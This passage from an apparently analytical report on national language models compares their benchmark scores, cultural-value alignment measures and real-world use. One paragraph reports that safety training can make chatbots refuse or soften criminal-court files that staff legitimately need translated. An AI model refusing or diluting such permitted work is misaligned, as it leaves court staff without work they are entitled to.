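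In the columns with the instruction, where the models were told which country the question was about, both sizes of Gervásio scored slightly below the Llama models they came from and far below Google's Gemini. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught Gervásio to assume its user was Portuguese. That helps users who don't mention their country, but an operator can get the same benefit and more by adding one sentence to a foreign model's system prompt.

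The test is also tilted against ChatGPT and similar chatbots, because its guidelines asked for questions they would ideally get wrong. Several of the researchers had built Gervásio. The questions still have short factual answers, such as the year of a revolution, so the test covers Portuguese people's knowledge better than their behaviour.

### National models beside newer foreign ones

All the models in these two studies have since been overtaken. More recent tests cover fewer national models, but they include stronger foreign ones.

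The largest comes from EPFL, one of the two Swiss institutes that built Apertus. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 exam and licensing questions from 86 countries in 91 languages, most of them never published before. They sorted the questions into four kinds:

- The answer is the same everywhere, as in mathematics.
- The answer depends on the country, as with speed limits.
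- The question concerns a place but the answer is widely documented, as with major historical events.
- The answer appears mainly in local sources, as with folk customs or regional dishes.

This sorting measures the problem Branco and colleagues complained about. The four commercial models scored on average 14.5 points lower on local knowledge than on widely documented facts, and the open-weight models 14.4 points lower. But the commercial models still scored far higher than Apertus on local questions. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 75.2 percent and the larger Apertus model 32.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted the questions, and people who labelled a sample agreed with it about three-quarters of the time.

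Lack of knowledge may not be the only reason Apertus did so badly. Its model with 70 billion weights scored 38.5 percent overall, only half a point more than its model with 8 billion, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 gained 20 points between the same two sizes. The models had to reply with the letter of the right answer, and the researchers acknowledge that this format also tests how well a model follows instructions.

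Language was also part of the problem, since Apertus did better when the questions were translated into English, despite its multilingual training. Gemini did better in the original languages, especially on local knowledge, where it scored 12 points higher than in English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which tested commercial models alongside Greek, Polish, Arabic and Persian adaptations, found that models were generally more proficient in English, but that nearly all of them had an advantage in the local language for local knowledge. A foreign model can therefore learn a good deal about a country from text in the country's language, if it handles the language well.

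Poland has two competing national model families, Bielik and the government's PLLuM. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports that Bielik scored 71.8 percent on a test of 600 questions about Polish history, traditions, arts and language. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 95.8, according to *SOTA Linguistic and Cultural Competency benchmarks and papers with code* on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results. *Bielik 11B v3* also reports that PLLuM's largest chat model scored 72.6 on a Polish test of emotional understanding, while Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 72.5.

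Results from Nigeria show that training a model on a language doesn't teach it facts about the country. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about population and health statistics, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. N-ATLaS, a Llama model with 8 billion weights adapted to Nigerian languages, got 12 percent right in Hausa and 6 percent in Igbo, compared with 29 and 31 percent for GPT-5.6. N-ATLaS recalled the fewest facts in Igbo, although its developers had used about 200,000 Igbo examples, as many as for Hausa, and their human evaluation had rated its Igbo above its Yoruba.

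GPT-5.6 knew little about Nigerian statistics either. The three strongest models scored 66 to 79 percent on the same questions about Britain and the United States. Most of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report, so the test partly measures whether a model has memorised that report. When Afolabi and colleagues extended the work to all 54 African countries, in English only, the best model scored 96 percent on culture, 98 percent on politics and 26 percent on statistics.

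### Who writes the tests

National programmes often write their own tests, as AI Singapore did for Lao and Khmer. Portugal's AMALIA, a publicly funded model with 9 billion weights released in July 2026, is the best-documented case. Its builders adapted it from EuroLLM, a European model, and wrote several new tests alongside it. One of them, *ALBA* (Vieira, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), has 800 questions on European Portuguese written by two language experts on the team. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the answers, and the team checked its marking against experts' scores for 720 answers. In one example, a correct explanation of "crocodile tears" loses a point because part of it is in Brazilian Portuguese.

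The table sets the builders' results beside the other comparisons.

| Test | Who wrote it | National model | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams from 86 countries | EPFL, a builder of Apertus, with others | Apertus 70B: 38.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 79.7; GPT-5.5: 77.5 |
| Polish language and culture | Polish researchers | Bielik 11B: 71.8 | Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview: 95.8 |
| Nigerian statistics, in Hausa | Amazon's cloud business and Obafemi Awolowo University | N-ATLaS: 12 | GPT-5.6: 29 |
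| Portuguese school exams | Official exams, collected by AMALIA's builders | AMALIA: 68.4 | Qwen 3 8B: 82.8 |
| Portuguese linguistics (ALBA) | AMALIA's builders | AMALIA: 43.6 | Gemma 3 12B: 51.1; Qwen 3 8B: 49.8 |
| Writing European rather than Brazilian Portuguese | AMALIA's builders | AMALIA: 95.9 | Gemma 3 12B: 88.3; Qwen 3 8B: 18.9 |

Builders sometimes report that their own models did badly. AMALIA scored lower than a Chinese model of about the same size on Portugal's school exams, and EPFL published poor results for Apertus. The choice of models for comparison can matter more than who runs the tests. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) compares AMALIA only with models of up to 12 billion weights, so it doesn't show how AMALIA would do against the chatbots most people use.

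Outside tests are rarer. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026), from Lusófona University in Lisbon, examined whether social scientists could use AMALIA to label texts. The models had to decide whether each of 748 Reddit posts, translated into European Portuguese, expressed a moral stance on authority. AMALIA matched human judgements almost as well as two much larger foreign models, scoring 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.77 for Llama 3.3 and 0.75 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

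Pita then split the definition into simple questions, such as whether the post judged how a powerful person had behaved, and combined the answers by a fixed rule. AMALIA's score fell to 0.36, while GPT-OSS stayed at 0.73. AMALIA had often reached the right label by a shortcut, such as reacting to general outrage in a post that happened to mention a president. The study covers one concept, but it cost only 30 euros, so expense doesn't explain why outsiders seldom check national models.

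### Where national training still adds something

The case for national models is strongest for a language variety overshadowed by a larger one. Most Portuguese text online is Brazilian, and most models write Brazilian Portuguese even when told to write European Portuguese. Qwen 3, which did best on the Portuguese school exams, scored 18.9 out of 100 for keeping to European Portuguese in conversation. AMALIA, which a Portuguese team built from EuroLLM, scored 95.9. EuroLLM itself scored 70.5, so much of the result comes from the team's own work.

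Google's Gemma 3 came close to AMALIA on that test, in which the models had explicit instructions to write European Portuguese. In a smaller test, the models had to choose between a European and a Brazilian word for each gap in 70 sentences. Gemma chose the European word 21 percent of the time and AMALIA 67 percent. Gemma, like Llama in the Tuguesice-PT experiment, seems able to adapt to Portugal but doesn't do so by default.

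Very small languages leave more room for local work. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports tests in which models translated texts through a series of languages and back. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones. The next best model scored 43.7 on the African and South American sequences. *Nsanku* (2026), a comparison of 19 models on translation for 43 Ghanaian languages, also found that three commercial models did best, but an average of 23 out of 100 on two measures of overlap with a reference translation was enough to reach the top tier.

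A local model can do better in such a language, at least on grammar. *TatBLiMP* (2026) tested models on Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, so guessing would score 50 percent. Two models trained on Tatar, with 125 million and 478 million weights, picked the grammatical sentence about 97 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for Gemma 4, which has 31 billion weights, and 80 percent for a 120-billion-weight model from OpenAI. Qwen 3, which officially supports Tatar, scored 81 percent. A small model can be good at grammar and still lack general knowledge, as N-ATLaS showed in Nigeria, so such models suit spelling checkers and other narrow language tools better than general question answering.

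None of these tests covers speech or official style. National institutions have an advantage in both because they already hold the material or can collect it, such as Iceland's voice recordings and Ticino's confidential documents. The local data may matter more than who trained the model. Microsoft used Iceland's open data in its own speech recogniser, and a canton could adapt a foreign open-weight model to its documents as well as it could a Swiss one.

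## Whose values national models express

Researchers study whose values a model expresses by comparing its answers with people's answers to large opinion surveys. The fullest such test of national models comes from India. A research team compared six models built for Indian users with six built for users everywhere, and concluded that the Indian models came no closer to Indian values and practices. The published figures support most of that conclusion, but on opinion questions they show the Indian models doing better than the team concluded.

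### Twelve models and four tests

The Indian models had between 7 and 24 billion weights. Four of them are fine-tuned versions of foreign models that the team also tested, so comparing each with its original shows what the Indian training changed. Sarvam-M comes from Mistral 3.1, Aryabhatta from Google's Gemma, and Airavata and Gajendra from Llama 2. Nanda builds on Llama 3, and an Indian company seems to have trained Krutrim 2 from scratch. The other foreign models tested were Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

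Each model went through four tests:

- Ten questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries. Social scientists use the answers to place each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. The team asked each question 100 times and placed the models on the same map.
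- 94 questions from the Pew Research Center's international polls, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. The team kept only questions on which Indians and Americans clearly differ.
- Multiple-choice questions about customs from a collection called CulturalBench, 46 on India and 20 on the United States. One asks which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey.
- Short scenes from a collection called NormAd, 29 of them set in India. The model must say whether somebody's behaviour was acceptable, for example when a guest passes the salt with only her left hand.

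The team first asked every question in English. It then tried telling the model that it was an average person in India, and translating the question into Hindi but keeping the instructions in English. It also tried prompts entirely in Hindi, but dropped them from most tests because the models followed Hindi instructions poorly. The main results therefore show how models made for speakers of Indian languages answer in English.

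No model fell in India's quarter of the map, which combines traditional and survival values. Aryabhatta matched India on tradition but was closer to Western countries on self-expression, and Gajendra did the reverse. With plain English prompts, the United States was closer to India on these ten questions than any Indian model was.

Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the foreign ones about 20 percent closer to India and the Indian ones only 6 percent. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18 percent closer, but mainly as a side effect of moving them towards the United States. Sarvam-M came closest to India among the Indian models, and under some prompts it was closer than the United States is, but the Mistral model it started from was closer still.

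### Measuring which country a model leans towards

For the Pew questions the team did not ask for written answers. It read off the probability that a model gave to each answer option and compared these probabilities with the shares of Indians and Americans who had chosen each option. The similarity between two sets of shares is 1 minus a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon distance. It equals 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when they have no option in common. The team then subtracted one similarity from the other:

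CAD = similarity to Indian answers − similarity to American answers

CAD stands for cultural alignment differential. A positive value means that the model leans towards India and a negative one that it leans towards the United States. The same value can mean different things on different questions, because a model has little room to lean either way where the two populations nearly agree. The team therefore divided by the room available:

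normalised CAD = CAD / (1 − similarity between Indian and American answers)

In an invented example, a model's answers have a similarity of 0.50 to the Indian answers and 0.60 to the American ones, and the two populations' answers have a similarity of 0.55 to each other. CAD is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, the room is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, and dividing CAD by the room gives −0.22. This puts the model 22 percent of the way to the American end. A model that copied the American answers exactly would have similarities of 0.55 and 1, which gives −0.45 / 0.45 = −1.

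Sarvam-M's average was 22 percent towards the United States, probably only slightly more than Mistral's, which the published averages imply was about 19 percent. All the foreign models that the team could measure leaned American. The team could not measure GPT-4o because the method needs internal figures that OpenAI does not release. Krutrim and Nanda also leaned American by a statistically significant margin, while Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra stayed near zero. No model leaned significantly towards India in plain English. Prompting barely helped, changing the Indian models' scores by an average of 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1.

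### One question worked through

Pew asked people whether military rule would be a good way of governing their country. The table gives the answers in percent, with the probabilities from Sarvam-M and Llama 3.1.

| Answer | Indians | Americans | Sarvam-M | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30 | 4 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Somewhat good | 23 | 13 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Somewhat bad | 11 | 19 | 1 | Under 1 |
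| Very bad | 17 | 63 | 98 | 99 |
| Refused | 19 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

These percentages give Sarvam-M a similarity of about 0.21 to the Indian answers and 0.56 to the American ones. The similarity between the two populations is about 0.48. Sarvam-M's normalised CAD on this question is therefore close to −0.7, a strong American lean. Its answers are also more emphatic than those of the Americans, nearly one in five of whom did not call military rule bad.

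The measure can score a model with no view as closer to Indian opinion than to American opinion. By the same arithmetic, a model that gave each of the five options 20 percent would have a similarity of about 0.86 to the Indian answers and 0.54 to the American ones, and a normalised CAD of about +0.6. This happens because Indian opinion on this question is divided, so the Indian answers are spread more evenly across the options.

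### What Indian training changed

The table lists all twelve models, with each Indian model under the foreign model it came from where the team tested both. The scores are for questions asked in English, with no mention of the user's country unless the question itself included it. Guessing would score 25 percent on customs and 33 percent on etiquette.

| Model | Starting point | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | Indian customs, % right | Indian etiquette, % right |
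|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Foreign model | 0.33 | 0.43 | 81 | 61 |
| Sarvam-M 24B | Mistral 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 79 | 35 |
| Gemma 7B | Foreign model | 0.23 | 0.34 | 50 | 48 |
| Aryabhatta 8B | Gemma | 0.59 | 0.57 | 53 | 38 |
| Llama 2 7B | Foreign model | 0.47 | 0.51 | 57 | 36 |
| Airavata 7B | Llama 2 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 52 | 36 |
| Gajendra 7B | Llama 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 45 | 37 |
| Nanda 10B | Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 61 | 36 |
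| Krutrim 2 12B | Apparently from scratch | 0.35 | 0.46 | 73 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Foreign model | 0.41 | 0.55 | 73 | 40 |
| Aya 8B | Foreign model | 0.29 | 0.38 | 68 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | Foreign model | Not measured | Not measured | 85 | 53 |

In all four pairs, the Indian version's answers resemble Indian opinion more than its foreign parent's do. Sarvam-M scores 0.44 against its parent's 0.33, and Aryabhatta scores 0.59 against 0.23. This gain does not show in CAD because the models also moved towards American opinion, in Sarvam-M's case by slightly more than towards Indian opinion. But the gain may not mean that the models absorbed Indian views. Airavata and Gajendra scored close to chance on the etiquette questions, which suggests that they often spread their probability over the options, and a spread-out answer resembles almost any divided population.

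Knowledge of Indian customs fell in three of the four pairs. Sarvam-M's score fell from 81 to 79 percent, a difference of about one question out of 46. The team calls this drop statistically significant because it asked the model each question 120 times. The repetition shows that the drop did not come from random variation in the model's answers, but not that it would hold on 46 other questions. Gajendra's loss of 12 points, about six questions, is stronger evidence of a decline. All twelve models did better on American customs than on Indian ones, though the American questions may have been easier.

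Sarvam-M did worst on etiquette, where it got 35 percent right and Mistral got 61, a difference of seven or eight scenes out of 29. In one scene, someone passes the salt with their left hand, which many Indians find disrespectful. Mistral correctly marked this as unacceptable and Sarvam-M marked it as acceptable. When the team stated the rule in the question, for example "a culture where people avoid eating with their left hand", Mistral scored 78 percent and Sarvam-M 64. Sarvam-M had therefore lost some ability to apply a rule as well as some knowledge of Indian manners.

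The team suspects that the training material is responsible. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English example answers into Hindi or other Indian languages. They used only a little text written by Indians, including about 6,000 Hindi articles from the how-to site WikiHow. Translated examples keep their American content, just as the converted examples used to train the Taiwanese chatbot kept their mainland content. The team did not test its hypothesis by training a model on untranslated examples.

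Training a national model on local people's rankings of its answers may mostly teach it to be useful, rather than pass on their values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined why people in an earlier data set had preferred one chatbot reply to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 percent mentioned factual accuracy. People mentioned agreement with values no more often when the two replies expressed very different values than when they differed moderately.

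### A writing assistant for Indian users

Survey questions differ greatly from ordinary use, so the Indian team also ran an experiment in which 115 Indian participants, recruited online, wrote short essays on subjects such as their favourite food, festival and public figure. Of these, 24 wrote unaided, 36 received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, 29 received them from Sarvam-M, and 26 received them from Sarvam-M after the team had told it to help an Indian user.

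Sarvam-M's first suggestions for a food or a public figure were non-Indian 92 percent of the time, much like GPT-4o's. These included pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and Malala Yousafzai, so they were not all Western. For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, an American Independence Day custom.

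The instruction about the Indian user made every first suggestion Indian, but the descriptions were still full of travel-brochure phrases such as "spices that tell a story". The team then used software to score how closely each essay resembled those of the unaided writers. The average was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with the instructed Sarvam-M. The Indian model's advantage is statistically significant but small. The team didn't give GPT-4o the same instruction, so the experiment can't show whether an Indian model gains more from it than a foreign one would.

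### Whether better language brings closer values

Governments often assume that a model fluent in the national language will also reflect the nation's outlook. *Multilingual != Multicultural* tested this assumption on Google's Gemma 2 family and three successive OpenAI models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. The Oxford researchers never named a country in their prompts, because chatbot users rarely mention their nationality. They asked each model, in the language under test, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to report the replies. Another model classified the invented replies as for or against, and the share in favour was the topic's score. The researchers then checked whether topics with high scores were also popular in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

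Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills also came closer to local values in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, the link held only in English. It was too weak to be sure of in Danish and Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models were further from Dutch values. The published version adds the OLMo models of the American institute AI2, whose results were also inconsistent. The researchers suggest that better language skills may help a model understand the topic and the task up to a threshold, beyond which other things matter more.

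In Dutch, five of the six models came closer to American values than to Dutch ones. The same pattern held for three models in Danish and none in Portuguese. The Dutch result is some evidence against the view that training on national text gives a model national values, since most Dutch text comes from the Netherlands and Belgium. It fits better with the view that developers set values in post-training, which they do mostly in English.

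Even the best match in the study was weak, with a correlation of around 0.4 out of a possible 1. The surveyed countries mostly correlate with one another at between 0.7 and 0.95, because people nearly everywhere agree about many of the topics. As on the Indian map, another country was usually a better guide to local values than the model. Some of this gap is noise, since a model's answers shifted far more when the researchers reworded the questions than answers would between two random samples from the same country. How consistently a model answered repeated questions predicted its closeness to local values better than its language skill did.

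In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) put 63 survey questions in 11 languages to ten models. Asking in a country's language moved the answers somewhat towards that country's values, and asking the model to take the country's point of view moved them further. Doing both worked no better than asking for that point of view in English. Whatever the prompt, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Their answers were fairly neutral on most subjects and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance.

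Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* that the pattern differs by subject. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini how far 13 actions can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the languages that the surveys had used in each country. In every language, the model almost totally condemned cheating on taxes and taking bribes. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where countries differ greatly, its answers clustered around the level typical of rich Western countries. The exception was political violence, on which its answers varied more between languages than real opinion does between countries.

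Part of this bunching comes from the method. Vicario and colleagues derived each country's model answers only from its survey languages, so Argentina, Chile and Mexico, where all the interviews were in Spanish, get identical answers however much their people's views differ. This does not explain the bunching between Western and other countries, which mostly use different languages.

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared several foreign models' answers about religion with Pew's surveys in 12 Asian countries and territories. Asking questions in the local language usually brought the answers closer to public opinion. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, where switching from English to Sinhala cut the Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.47 to 0.32. A second measure of distance fell only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.47.

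### Models trained from scratch

Most of the Indian models started from the weights of an American or French company's model, so their American lean might have come from those weights. Testing models that national teams trained from scratch would show whether the lean persists without a foreign base. Very few such tests exist, and their results conflict.

Krutrim is the only candidate for a from-scratch model in the Indian comparison. It had the best etiquette score of the six Indian models and came second to Sarvam-M on customs, but its opinions leaned towards the United States about as much as Sarvam-M's did. This suggests that starting from random weights is not enough by itself to avoid that lean, although the evidence comes from one model. A team that trains from scratch on web text still trains largely on the writing of Americans and Europeans.

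Yao and colleagues compared the answers of AI models with those of people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The models included regional ones from East and Southeast Asia, such as SEA-LION and EXAONE, which LG trained from scratch. Asking the models to play a member of the local culture brought their answers closer to those of local people, but a substantial gap remained. A small random sample of local people represented the whole group better than the models did.

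The most evidence is on Chinese models, because Chinese companies have trained many strong models from scratch. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in these models. It also describes a 2024 comparison by Liu and colleagues with contrary results, in which GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini expressed individualist values and the Chinese models ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist ones. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) supports Liu and colleagues' findings. It found, for example, that American models agreed that developed countries should shorten the working year while Chinese models disagreed, and that Chinese models were more accepting of hierarchy.

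That last comparison questioned each group of models in its own language, so it can't separate the effect of the builder from the effect of the language. Vicario and colleagues found that a single American model's moral judgements changed with the language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked all their models in the same set of languages and found remarkably similar patterns whatever country a model came from. Their design suits this question better. Chinese models also have to pass the state's content tests before release, so a difference between them and American models would not prove that national pre-training text caused it.

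A cleaner experiment would change one ingredient at a time. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a post-training experiment that first brought each model to agree about equally with two opposed groups of people, then varied only the final stage of training. A national programme could do the same with pre-training by building two small models from scratch, one with a large share of national text and one without, and then training both on the same example answers. Small models would be enough for this test and would cost far less than a model meant for use.

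The other obvious objection to the Indian results is that the models were small, as none had more than 24 billion weights. This does not apply to the comparisons within pairs, where the derived model is about as large as its base. The Indian team also replied that the makers promote these models as culturally grounded but test them mainly on language, and that companies treat them as prototypes for bigger ones. Larger derived models now exist. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a Singaporean model with 120 billion weights, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron, that beat its base on tests of Southeast Asian culture and general knowledge. Those tests measure what a model knows about the region but do not show whose values it expresses.

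### What a survey can measure in a chatbot

A survey makes people choose an option, and researchers make models do the same. For the map, the Indian team told the models not to abstain, because some refused to answer questions on subjects such as abortion. These forced choices may be a poor guide to how a chatbot replies in use, when it can decline, ask what the user means or set out several views. The Pew comparison in the Indian study relies on the probabilities that models give to the first piece of an answer. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites 2024 research which found that, in chat models, these probabilities do not match the answer the model goes on to write.

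Questionnaires are a rough guide to people's values too. Yao and colleagues gave participants a standard values questionnaire, then asked them to rank the values that mattered in concrete situations, such as a family dispute. A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Priorities also varied by subject. Across the four countries, people ranked conformity above independence on questions of law and rights, but independence far above conformity on how to live their own lives. A model could match a country's questionnaire answers and still give advice that few people there would recognise as reflecting their values.

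People can also give the same answer because of different values. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted media companies to answer for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore cared about whether information was accurate and could be checked, while the one from China cared about public safety and social order. They could easily have disagreed about a true report that might cause panic, but a test that recorded only their first answer would have scored them the same.

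The choice of measure can affect how well a model appears to match public opinion as much as the choice of model. Shankar and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini matched Asian opinion at 95.2 percent on non-religious questions and 90.2 percent on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 94.6 and 89.9. The Indian team's similarities for its models run from 0.23 to 0.61. The two studies used different models, questions and measures. The measure used by Shankar and colleagues gives partial credit for nearby answers. If every person answers "very bad" and a model puts all its probability on "somewhat bad", the next of four options, it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The Indian team's similarity would be 0, because the two sets of answers share no option, so a ministry could honestly report either number for the same model.

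*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, tests whether models still rank in the same order when the questions are reworded. If model A looks more traditional than model B in one wording and less so in another, the test has measured the wording. A government that wants to say its model shares the nation's values should at least be able to show that the model's ranking is stable across wordings.

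### Whether a model should agree with the majority

Sarvam-M's answer on military rule is one of its clearer failures by the Indian team's formula. It gave 98 percent to "very bad", while 30 percent of Indian respondents called military rule very good and another 23 percent somewhat good. Few people would want this failure corrected. India's constitution makes the country a democratic republic, and a government that put a chatbot into its public services could hardly let it recommend rule by the army. The national values in the constitution and the poll contradict each other here, and the formula counts only the poll. The Swiss charter for Apertus took constitutional principles as its starting point instead, and would favour the constitution over the poll.

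It is also unclear how a model should reflect a divided public in conversation. If its probabilities matched the poll exactly, out of 100 users who asked about military rule, 30 would read that it was very good, 17 that it was very bad, and 19 would get no answer. That would be right for simulating a survey but strange in an adviser. Besides this matching of proportions, Sorensen and colleagues proposed two alternatives in 2024. A model can lay out the range of reasonable views in every reply, or adopt whichever view its user asks for.

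The best reply to the question on military rule would lay out the arguments, explain what the constitution provides, and mention that about half of the Indians surveyed favoured military rule. This would tell an Indian user more about India than "very good" or "very bad". But a test that measures the probability a model gives to each listed answer can't reward this reply, because it doesn't pick one. The Indian team acknowledges that neutrality may be desirable in a global model but counts it as a failure in a regional one, a standard that is hard to defend for political questions.

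Other questions in the same study call for a different answer. Somebody who asks whether it is rude to pass the salt with the left hand wants to know what the people at the table will think, so a model that goes by American manners gives Indian users the wrong answer. Pew's question about the danger from Iran's government lies in between. Thirteen percent of Indians called it a great danger, against 51 percent of Americans, and Sarvam-M assigned that answer 48 percent. An Indian who uses Sarvam-M to follow foreign affairs gets something close to the American assessment of a country with which India has its own relations. Sovereign models were supposed to end this dependence. Even so, the remedy is to have the model explain where the two assessments come from, not to make it repeat what most Indians think about Iran.

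A model that matches a national average may still favour some regions or communities over others. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) collected everyday customs from five regions of India and found that all five gave the same answer to only 39.4 percent of the questions. On questions where the regions differed, eight leading models were right between 13.4 and 20.9 percent of the time. Models chose answers from Central and North India 30 to 40 percent more often than they should have. Shankar and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, despite its 95 percent result, rated negative descriptions of Sunni and Shia Muslims, Jains and Parsis as more plausible than positive ones, and did the opposite for Hindus and Sikhs.

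Training a model to match survey answers can make this worse. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers from the World Values Survey and reports that models that agreed more closely with a country captured less of the variety of views within it. A ministry that rewards its builders for a higher alignment score could end up with a model that expresses the typical opinion more firmly than the typical citizen does, as Sarvam-M already does with the American view of military rule.

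Tests in which people rate whole replies, such as the Arabic AraBehave, avoid some of these problems because the model doesn't have to pick an option from a list. But if raters split between the highest and lowest marks, the average would look the same as for a reply that everyone found mediocre. Keeping the individual marks would require no further rating, and it would let a government see which citizens a national model serves badly.

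## Who uses national models and who maintains them

Researchers usually test a national model around its launch. After that, somebody has to run it on servers, build it into services, correct its mistakes and replace it when it becomes outdated. Governments announce budgets and launch dates but seldom publish how many people use the model.

### Published figures on use

The firmest figure on use is for Apertus. In an interview published by ti&m, a Swiss IT company, the project reported more than 2.5 million downloads but said it can't fully track actual use. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because one developer may download the same model many times and a single copy on a public server may serve thousands of people.

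| Programme | What is public about its use | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | More than 2.5 million downloads, regular use by the canton of Ticino, a pilot at the Federal Supreme Court | Unknown to the project itself |
| AMALIA, Portugal | A minister's statement that it is in use in culture, education, justice and defence | None given with the statement |
| SEA-LION, Singapore | Versions that partners in Thailand and Indonesia helped to build | None in its builders' account |
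| Syaivo, Ukraine | Public access planned for January 2027 | None yet |
| Free assistant for all residents, South Korea | The government has chosen the builders | None yet |

Lu and colleagues advise governments to ask, before paying for a national model, whether people will choose to use it. They cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 88 percent of the market for business access to language models through programming interfaces. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires anyone to use its national model, and both expect people to use commercial models for many ordinary tasks.

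South Korea's plan for a free assistant deals with adoption more directly. Consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will build it, and all three already have millions of customers. But KT and Kakao are not among the finalists in the national model contest, so many residents could get a free state-backed assistant that doesn't run on the winning model.

After a model's weights are published, someone still has to host it before the public can use it as a chatbot. The organisation Public AI offers citizens and developers access to Apertus and other publicly funded models. CUDO Compute's *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives* says that public projects often lack the resources or time to build their own infrastructure. CUDO sells computing capacity, so it benefits from that conclusion.

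### Confidential translation in Ticino

The best-documented government use of a national model is Ticino's translation tool, which the Apertus project announced on its website in March 2026. The canton handles many documents with private information that it can't send to an outside service. Artificialy, a company co-founded by a professor at the canton's university, made the tool by fine-tuning the smaller Apertus model, which has 8 billion weights.

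EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* gives the company's test scores. Before fine-tuning, the small Apertus model scored 90 percent, Meta's Llama Scout 91.4 and the large Apertus model 92. Fine-tuning raised the small model's score to 94, so it helped more than switching to a model nearly nine times as large. The small model is also much cheaper to run on the canton's own machines.

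Ticino seems to have given up no capability on this task, although CNAS presents it as an example of accepting "diminished capability for domestic control". The scores don't show that the canton needed a Swiss model either, because the company compared a fine-tuned Apertus with a Llama model that had not been fine-tuned. Llama might have done as well if it had been fine-tuned on the same documents. The company was also testing its own product.

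Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court translate and summarise criminal files that may describe violence or abuse in detail, and safety training can make a chatbot refuse such text or tone it down. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) includes instructions for a court assistant to reproduce disturbing material in full, without refusing, softening it or adding warnings. A court that runs its own model can also retrain it, which it can't do with a chatbot it rents. Any open-weight model would allow this, whatever its country of origin.

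### A public-service chatbot on ten processors

Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, opened a chatbot in January 2025 to answer questions about more than 2,300 public services, from passports to pensions. A large global technology company supplies it. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, built a rival that runs on local machines. It handles a question in three steps:

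1. A search program finds the page and section titles closest to the question, and the language model uses them to decide whether the question concerns public services. If it doesn't, the chatbot asks the user to rephrase it.
2. The search program picks up to three relevant pages from a copy of the portal. It gives equal weight to shared words and to similarity of meaning.
3. The language model writes an answer using those pages.

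The researchers wrote 125 questions that the portal answers and 21 that a public-service chatbot should decline, such as how to book a vet through the national health service. They added a wordier version of each, for 292 in total. Meta's Llama 3.3 then scored each reply from 0 to 5 on how closely it matched a reference answer.

| System | Short questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with search | 4.14 | 3.97 |
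| Commercial gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without search | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B without search | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with search | 2.84 | 2.70 |

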